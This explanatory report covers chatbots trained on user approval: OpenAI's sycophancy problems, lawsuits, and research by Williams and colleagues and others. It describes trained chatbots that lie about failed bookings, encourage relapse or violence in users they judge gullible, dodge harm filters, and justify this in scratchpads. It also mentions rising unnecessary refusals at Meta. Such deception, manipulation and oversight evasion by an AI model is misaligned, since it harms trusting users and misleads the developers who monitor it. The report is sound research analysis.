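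These are large improvements, and the measurements on real traffic are more convincing than the test scores because they come from ordinary conversations. But a score used as a training reward is a weak test of the resulting model, because the model may have learned kinds of flattery that the grader misses. The system card doesn't say whether testing and training used independent graders.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, says that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how, and was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It says that OpenAI cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness.

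Tracking return visits would not have caught the April problem, since HH did well on that measure. Frequent visits also don't necessarily mean that users benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but a company that judges satisfaction only by visits would count these people among its most satisfied customers.

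Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. According to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the company was making the model "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback, and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This is roughly how the process was supposed to work after April, with OpenAI testing for sycophancy when it made changes users asked for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

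OpenAI still learns from deployment feedback in other ways. It continuously trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer each message, on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models. OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors, and an automatic grader with web access checks the new answers. Using feedback for testing in this way seems safer, because users' complaints only determine which questions are tested, and the grader decides whether the answers are right.

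### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI's later reports cover sycophancy in less depth. There is no section on it in the May *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), or the August report *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update to ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but outsiders can't use these reports to track the score from one release to the next. The August report does fit OpenAI's promise to explain incremental updates, since it covers new versions of models released a month earlier.

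The reports do include related tests. In late 2025, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) to its standard checks before a release. These checks cover some of the worst effects of an overly agreeable chatbot, but they might not detect one that praises bad business plans without encouraging anyone to depend on it.

In August 2026, OpenAI again had to weigh worrying offline results against reassuring online ones. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, released the model, and said it would investigate why the results differed. Unlike the April 2025 A/B test, which measured whether users liked the model, these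 online experiments tested for harmful answers.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used a method that could detect flattery without relying on user approval. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another. An automatic grader then checked the new answers for bad behaviour, such as hiding uncertainty or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Because an older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, the method can miss problems that would have built up gradually with the new model.

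*FIGS* (2026), an outside test of eight recent models, found that sycophancy commonly builds up gradually. Of the failures its graders cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. The test has 390 scenarios in which a model should resist agreeing and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios under an ordinary system prompt and only 3.1% when instructed to prioritise accuracy. However, those instructions also made it too reluctant to support people who deserved it, and its failure rate in the validation scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

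*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how strongly models validated people describing conflicts at work and in their personal lives. GPT-5.4 ranked around the middle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. Personal conflicts drew more sycophancy than work conflicts. Neither set of results can be compared directly with OpenAI's 2025 scores, because the scenarios and graders differ, but both suggest that the problem persisted well over a year after the April update.

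### The lawsuits

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025 and dozens of private suits by October 2026. The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026).

According to PPC Land, the Florida complaint cites the April episode and quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive answers. PPC Land also describes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

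On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures to protect users, according to Fortune (2026).

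Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards and work with states on industry-wide rules. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws.

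These reports describe no claim that training on users' ratings is itself unlawful. The closest is the allegation that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, and either side could use the April update as evidence. OpenAI has said the flattery was unintended, which would help its defence, but has also admitted releasing the model after its own testers expressed doubts. The states' demand for records on engagement and sycophancy might also reveal details missing from OpenAI's two accounts, such as how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had and how the model behaved without them.

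## Can training on approval teach a model to manipulate or deceive?

A chatbot can win approval by answering well or by influencing the person who rates the answer. Praise can lift a user's mood, a false report of success can change what they believe, and leaving out a risk can keep them from noticing a problem. The reward signal contains only the rating, so training reinforces these tactics as readily as honest help. This can happen without the model planning it. If some of its answers happen to mislead people and get better ratings as a result, training makes similar answers more common.

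This is a good reason to expect some feedback gaming, but two things might prevent it. A well-behaved model may manipulate so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce, and users may notice the manipulation and give it a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues tested the first safeguard and deliberately removed the second by simulating users who would reward harmful answers.

### Four kinds of simulated user

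They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
2. A language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest average ratings counted as thumbs-ups and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-downs.
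4. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, updated the chatbot, and the next round began with the new version.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising particular users. The researchers trained the chatbot until ratings stopped rising, then tested the highest-rated version, since a company would probably release that one.

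In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or a violent temper, and were pleased if the chatbot encouraged them to give in to it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a table or a flight with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation highly. In the political setting, users asked for the chatbot's opinion in words that revealed their own views.

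At first, every user was exploitable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Hide the failed booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky acts | Play down the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agree with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

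The trained chatbot told a chef who had given up heroin that a small hit before a critic's visit was "a great idea". It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter much. The booking chatbot told a couple planning their anniversary that their rooftop table was booked, although the booking tool had returned an error and an instruction not to give false information. At other times, it talked users out of the trip or acted as if it had never tried to book.

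Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had rarely behaved badly outside some of the advice conversations. The first safeguard therefore gave little protection. Training could only select from answers the chatbot already gave, but small differences between acceptable answers were enough to start shifting it towards harmful behaviour.

Ratings poorly reflected how much had changed. In the advice setting, the share of users who took the risky step rose sharply, but the chatbot's already high ratings rose by only about one point. A developer watching only the ratings could have missed the change.

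Some of the behaviour spread to settings where the chatbot had not trained. After training only on risky advice, it consistently lied about bookings, and its booking ratings rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But training on bookings did not make it more popular with exploitable therapy users.

### Harming two users in a hundred

Many real people who ask for help with an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than get permission to relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. The chatbot saw notes about each user, like those a product with memory might keep. Users whose notes said they trusted the chatbot's advice completely rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded appropriate help.

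The chatbot learned to harm exploitable users and behave well with the rest, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Mateo says he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. In one version of the notes about him, he is willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot offers to help. In the other, he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, and it tells him to shout more often and says his wife should be more submissive.

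This is hard to see in average ratings. With the 2% model, the average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among exploitable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among other users. The overall average rose from 6.74 to 7.13. If exploitable users' ratings had not changed, it would have been 7.08, so the harmful behavior toward them raised the overall average by about 0.04 points on a ten-point scale.

Reading random conversations would not reliably reveal it either. If the chatbot harmed every exploitable user, a reviewer who read 100 therapy conversations would find two harmful ones on average, but would have a 13% chance of finding none. In a general chatbot, where perhaps one conversation in a hundred resembles therapy, one conversation in 5,000 would be harmful.

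Williams and colleagues report that exploitable users suffered about as much harm when they were rare as when they were common. The effect may have been somewhat weaker when they were rare, since their approval ratings then rose only about half as much as when every user was exploitable.

### How well does the chatbot have to know the user?

Targeting pays only if the chatbot can tell the two kinds of user apart. Let p be the probability that a user is exploitable, given everything the chatbot has seen. When the chatbot trained only on exploitable users, its answers averaged 8.61 from exploitable users and 1.42 from the others. The original model's answers averaged 4.30 and 6.79. Using these figures as typical ratings for harmful and appropriate answers, a harmful answer earns more when

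8.61p + 1.42(1 − p) > 4.30p + 6.79(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 55%. If half of all users are exploitable, a slight hint is enough to pass that threshold. If only 2% are, the hint has to be about 60 times as common among exploitable users as among the others.

The notes in the 2% experiment were hints of that strength, because they practically stated who was exploitable. Williams and colleagues tried other cues in follow-up experiments. The chatbot learned to target users whose notes mentioned red things but not those whose notes mentioned blue things. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the only cues were subtle differences in what users wrote, the chatbot struggled until it had seen a second message. It then gave harmful answers in about 75% of conversations with exploitable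 users and 20% of those with other users.

However, half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable. The researchers showed that a chatbot can find a rare group from clear cues and a common group from weak cues, but they did not test a rare group with weak cues, which may be closer to a real product. They argue that the number of exploitable users in the data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. The number does matter more for whether the model can learn the pattern at all. But when the cues are weak, the share still determines whether targeting earns more approval, as they acknowledge.

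Real products may provide strong cues, since months of remembered conversation contain a lot of evidence about whether a user takes the chatbot's advice. Using paid raters is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing in two public datasets used to train models to be helpful and harmless. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those datasets made up 75% of the training data. The chatbot could learn to behave well on them and still learn from its own users that encouragement won their approval.

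The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. In some versions it gave a yes-or-no verdict, in one case guided by a list of written principles. In another it scored harm from 1 to 5, and they discarded anything above 2. They also tried treating harmful conversations as thumbs-downs instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

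In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool call and had been told that hiding errors was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from making them. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned a worry about subtitles. The chatbot told them that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. Blocking one tactic leaves the incentive in place, so another appears, and it may be harder to detect. Customers will discover a missing restaurant reservation when they arrive, but they may never realise that a chatbot talked them out of a festival because its booking tool had failed.

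Filtering failed differently in therapy talk. The judge recognised most harmful answers, and by the end it rejected almost every conversation, yet the chatbot had still become harmful. Williams and colleagues think that the chatbot extrapolated from mild cases. Suppose the first answers have harm scores between 1 and 2, and exploitable users prefer those near 2. Training on these ratings moves the next batch up to between 1.5 and 3. The filter discards everything above 2, but users again prefer the most harmful of the remaining answers, so training still pushes towards more harm. Training never rewards an answer scored 4, but the chatbot learns that more encouragement is better and eventually produces such answers.

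If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from the data would not be enough. A developer would also have to check that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, which is much harder.

The judge may be more useful for blocking answers before users see them. In therapy talk and politics, the answers it let through were much less harmful than average. It was worse at recognising when an answer discouraged the user or left out risks, so blocking would help less in the booking and advice settings. A stronger judge might notice more, but every version of the filter used GPT-4o-mini.

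### What standard tests missed

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how far a user's suggested answer changes the chatbot's accuracy. The second measures whether the chatbot's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

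| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

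The tests detected something in the two chatbots that agreed with everyone. But the chatbot that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better. The most misleading result came from the therapy chatbot trained with safety data. It scored as far safer than the model it started from, but it was still harmful, and the safety data had done little to protect its users.

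A likely reason is that the tests contain no failed bookings and no notes saying that the user trusts the chatbot completely. When a reader of their online summary suggested adding such cues, the researchers guessed that the scores would become much worse. A developer could give a chatbot the same questions with many different user profiles and compare the answers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

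### Reasons the chatbot gave

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes read it for signs of bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to write its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the user. They had not used scratchpads in training, so no reward had shaped the reasoning directly.

The reasoning usually justified the harmful answer as good for the user. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model advised him not to take it in only one of 20 answers. In one scratchpad, the model wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

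Occasionally the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad about exploiting the user's weaknesses. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the chatbot was instructed to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal until it reached "the root of my motivation". These instructions may produce dramatic motives whether or not those motives affected the answer. An example from the booking setting is more ordinary and perhaps more worrying, because a monitor looking for hostile intentions would find none. The chatbot planned to describe Bali's beaches and leave out the failed flight search, because "mentioning the error is not helpful".

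### How realistic were the experiments?

The most serious objection is that the researchers built the result into the raters. The instructions for an exploitable user described a person who would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The chatbot trained on those ratings learned to affirm overspending, but this shows nothing new about people. The experiment is more informative about how quickly safety training gave way, how selectively the chatbot behaved, and how badly the filters worked.

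Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a few real users give such ratings. Some people like being agreed with, rate too early or cannot see what the chatbot did. A few may reward bad answers on purpose, like the malicious raters in the study by Hilel and colleagues.

The booking setting is the best answer to the objection because it doesn't depend on unusual users. Anyone who can't see that a booking failed may thank the chatbot as if it had succeeded. The setting is unrealistic in that the tool fails every time, and real customers will eventually find out that they have no booking, but the developer may already have recorded their thumbs-up by then.

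The ratings were also unusually reliable and frequent. One conversation in eight received a rating, which always reflected how the simulated user felt. By comparison, the Google programmers described earlier rated 0.6% of answers. A company has far more conversations, but its ratings are less reliable. The simulated users' chatbots also had no second reward for accuracy or safety. Companies normally include one, and it can limit the effect of user ratings.

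The models were small and are now old. The researchers found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, since a more capable model should be better at identifying exploitable users, but newer models also get more safety training, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger. The experiments also don't show slow manipulation over a long conversation. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

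### Training models to win an audience

Training on approval from a simulated audience had a similar but smaller effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each message, and the models learned to imitate the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked the messages for problems.

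The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
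| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Across both methods, problems became more common after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation. Problems increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful and the simulated audience was not told to reward falsehoods. These results therefore complement the experiments with exploitable users.

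However, the effects are modest in absolute terms. The largest increase El and Zou report is 188.6% more disinformation, with Qwen's rate rising from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

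It is also unclear whether falsehoods made the pitches more persuasive. With the first method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but became no better at selling them. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%), but misrepresentation had risen by only about three per thousand pitches, so it can explain very little of that preference.

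### What has been shown with real people

Separate studies with real people support parts of the argument. People rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people at first liked the dishonest chatbot about as much as the honest one. Wen and colleagues (2024), whom Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on annotators' feedback can lead models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That is the closest evidence of learned deception, but it involves annotators rather than users, and the stakes were lower.

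Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on companion apps, including Chai, that are among the few known to train on users' reactions. This is a reason to investigate those apps, but it is weak evidence that the training caused the harm. Companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people, and nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without that training.

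Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation of real people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. These measurements don't identify what caused the model's behavior, but a developer could apply them to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether users' ratings were part of the reward.

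No public experiment appears to have tested this with real users. Williams and colleagues decided against it because repeatedly releasing new versions would be expensive, and exposing people to a chatbot that might encourage addiction or violence would raise ethical problems. Meta's experiment with hearts used real users' reactions in both training and a live test, but its safety checks measured answers to hostile prompts and refusals of harmless requests, so they could not show whether the chatbot had begun to treat its most trusting users differently.

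## What happens when a model is retrained on its users' reactions again and again?

A developer that trains on deployment feedback usually does so repeatedly. Users react to the current model's answers, the developer trains the next model on those reactions, and users then react to the new model. Each round's data therefore depends partly on the previous model. If a companion app's chatbot becomes more flirtatious, for example, its logs will contain more flirting. Users who dislike this may leave, and those who stay may come to expect it. The developer will then train the next model on the ratings of those who stayed.

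### When a prediction changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which change the outcome they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on new data, that data comes from customers whom the old model has already affected.

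Let θ be the current model and D(θ) the data that result from using it. Retraining chooses

θ_next = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it produces. Retraining then gives back the same model.

Suppose a reward model predicts the chance p that users will like a playful answer. If the chatbot had never been playful, 30% would like one. But a higher prediction makes the chatbot more playful, and users get used to it, so the true chance is

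q = 0.30 + 0.5p

The first reward model learns from users' reactions to a chatbot that was never playful, and predicts that they will like 30% of playful answers. Once the developer has trained the chatbot with it, users like 45% of them. The second reward model predicts 45%, and after the chatbot is trained with that one, approval rises to 52.5%. The increases halve each round until approval settles at 60%, where the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. The final reward model would be accurate in any test on current users, but half of the approval it predicts comes from the chatbot's influence on them.

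Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if changes to the model affect the data weakly enough and the error measure is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, if users like playful answers only while they are rare, retraining could alternate between a chatbot that is always playful and one that never is. A recent review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), adds that retraining can reach different stable points depending on where it starts.

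A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. In the example, the average squared error at the stable point is 0.24. A reward model that always predicted 100% approval would raise actual approval to 80%, and its error would be 0.20. It would be overconfident, but its error would be lower because it had made users easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

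Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The 30% who would like a playful answer anyway are what Hardt calls a stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If the developer adds a large enough penalty on big predictions, retraining settles on a multiple of that signal, however strongly the model influences the outcome. A reward model trained this way would still rank answers in the right order.

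That result holds only if the chatbot influences users' opinions of every kind of answer equally. Suppose that, without the chatbot's influence, 35% of users would like frank answers and 30% would like flattering ones, but users get used to flattery more easily, so the multiplier on p is 0.2 for frank answers and 0.5 for flattering ones. Without a penalty, approval settles at 44% for frank answers and 60% for flattering ones, which reverses the original order. A stronger penalty can restore that order, but the developer would have to know that it had been reversed.

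Hardt also shows how to use three successive models to measure the influence. In the playful example, the predictions were 30%, 45% and 52.5%. The strength of the influence is the second increase divided by the first, which is 7.5/15, or 0.5. Subtracting half of 30% from 45% then recovers the original 30%. A developer could use this method to estimate how much of its users' approval its own product had created. The simple version works only if nothing else changes between rounds, which is rarely true of a commercial chatbot.

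### Models that change their users

The reward model that always predicted 100% did well by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training leads to such a strategy. The paper describes a simulated news site that recommended articles and tried to predict users' clicks. Seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic, and users who saw articles they didn't care about visited less often.

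A recommender that learns only from its latest prediction is not rewarded for changing its users, because the benefit comes later. The researchers then added a second layer of selection by running 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

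Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so it can't tell us how strongly real readers respond. It does show that choosing between models can reward influence over people even when the training of each model doesn't. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train on single answers but choose which version to release with a week-long A/B test. A version that made people more attached to it during that week would have an advantage.

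The researchers tried moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that no recommender benefited from its own influence. This worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

When a user's opinions change, it is also unclear whether the old or the new ones should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but it makes him a believer. He then rates each later one +100. From the third theory onwards, his ratings add up to more than zero, so a system that maximises their total will convert him.

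Continuing to use Bob's original ratings, the obvious solution, doesn't work if the developer first asks him after he has become a believer. Those ratings will reward the system for keeping him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. Retraining the reward model may not help either, because Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. This problem particularly affects deployment feedback, since most of it comes from people who have already been using the product.

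Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences to serve, and find problems with all of them. Using only the person's final opinion leaves the system free to change that opinion. Using only the immediate reaction prevents slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which does its harm later. The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, so in Bob's case the system would do nothing. The researchers don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often manage to help friends whose wishes change. But developers have no formula for deciding which changes in their users are acceptable.

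*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated retraining when users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. In each round, users pick their favourite from several outputs, and the developer trains the next model on the picks. If the developer trains only on these picks, a style with a large enough early lead takes over completely. If the developer also adds enough data from a fixed outside source, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

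Repeated training on users' choices can amplify a small preference even if tastes stay the same, and mixing in fixed data can limit this. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are playful, and users who see two answers at a time choose a playful one over a plain one 60% of the time. If the developer trains only on their choices, the playful share rises to 55% after one round and 60% after two, and passes 90% after 11. If 30% of the training data instead comes from a fixed collection in which half the answers are playful, the share settles at about 61%. If users' tastes also drifted towards playfulness, the share would pass 90% sooner in the first case and settle at a higher level in the second.

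Wei and colleagues confirmed their results on small image generators and on GPT-2, an early language model. Outside data can therefore stop a product from collapsing into one style, but whoever chooses that data also helps decide what users come to like.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

CharacterFlywheel, the report by Nie and colleagues on Meta's character chatbots, is the fullest public account of this process in a live product. Meta built 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight that it released between August 2024 and April 2025.

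In each round, Meta collected conversations with the current version of the chatbot and filtered them for privacy and safety. It removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the data so a few popular characters would not dominate. Paid annotators compared answers, and Meta trained reward models on their choices. It then trained a new version and tested it on users for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

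The tests measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the chatbots during the week. Depth is how much active users used them, for example how many messages they sent. The table shows each version's change in engagement and how often a reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
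|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and only four raised both by a statistically significant amount. Retraining wasn't the only cause of the gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, as much as the whole version did. The main improvement in version 10 was that characters could send pictures without being asked. Still, the large gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 suggest that the process was good at producing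 chatbots that people used more.

None of these figures measures whether people were better off. Someone who sends 19% more messages may be having more fun, or may be finding it harder to stop. Meta checked for unsafe content and tracked problems such as preachiness and unnecessary refusals, but the report includes no measure of users' wellbeing. A week is also too short to show whether the extra use lasted.

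### What version 12 revealed

On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, a larger win rate than for any other release. On internal prompts, the win rate was only 43.7%, and real users sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored inaccurately. They decided to keep future win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

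The evidence for that limit is weak. Version 11 had already exceeded it and done very well. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the biggest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But any threshold is partly a guess when only one version has clearly failed.

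Reward models also went out of date quickly. Meta tested them on pairs of answers from live chats with annotators, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The September 2024 reward model chose correctly 61% of the time on that month's chats but only 50% to 51% on batches from October to December. By December, a new reward model trained on all the batches got 67% on the latest one. Meta had kept the annotators' instructions largely the same, so the drop more likely came from changes to the chatbot and the product. A developer that kept training against the old reward model would have been using a nearly random signal.

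Fresh prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. The copy trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

But recent conversations also pass on the current model's habits. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The chatbot's average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the prompts. Meta therefore began cleaning up the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

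These effects make it riskier to train directly on predicted reactions, which have the biases described earlier. For example, users tend not to give clarifying questions a thumbs-up. Repeated training can reinforce these biases. A chatbot trained to get thumbs-ups would ask fewer clarifying questions, so the next round's logs would contain fewer examples of such questions being useful.

Meta therefore used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers, and Meta kept the highest-ranked one if its score was high enough. This limits how much one round can change the chatbot. If the model writes eight candidates, no answer can be more than eight times as common among the selected answers as it was in the model's output. But the limit applies to each round separately, so after three rounds an answer that users' reactions consistently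 favoured could be up to 512 times as common. Selection slows the effect of a biased signal, giving staff more time to notice it, but doesn't remove the bias.

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting, because bad behaviour that appeared in one version went away within a few more versions. For example, unnecessary refusals rose from 17% of answers on an internal test in version 4 to 29% in version 5, and did not fall back below 17% until version 10, more than three months later. They fell because Meta was measuring refusals and changed its data to reduce them, so a problem that nobody measured would not have been corrected this way.

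### Coding tools that learn from acceptance

Cursor retrains its coding models much more often. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Their method needs fresh data because it uses a model's own suggestions to estimate how to improve that model, and suggestions from an older version would bias the estimate.

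Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing, since unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

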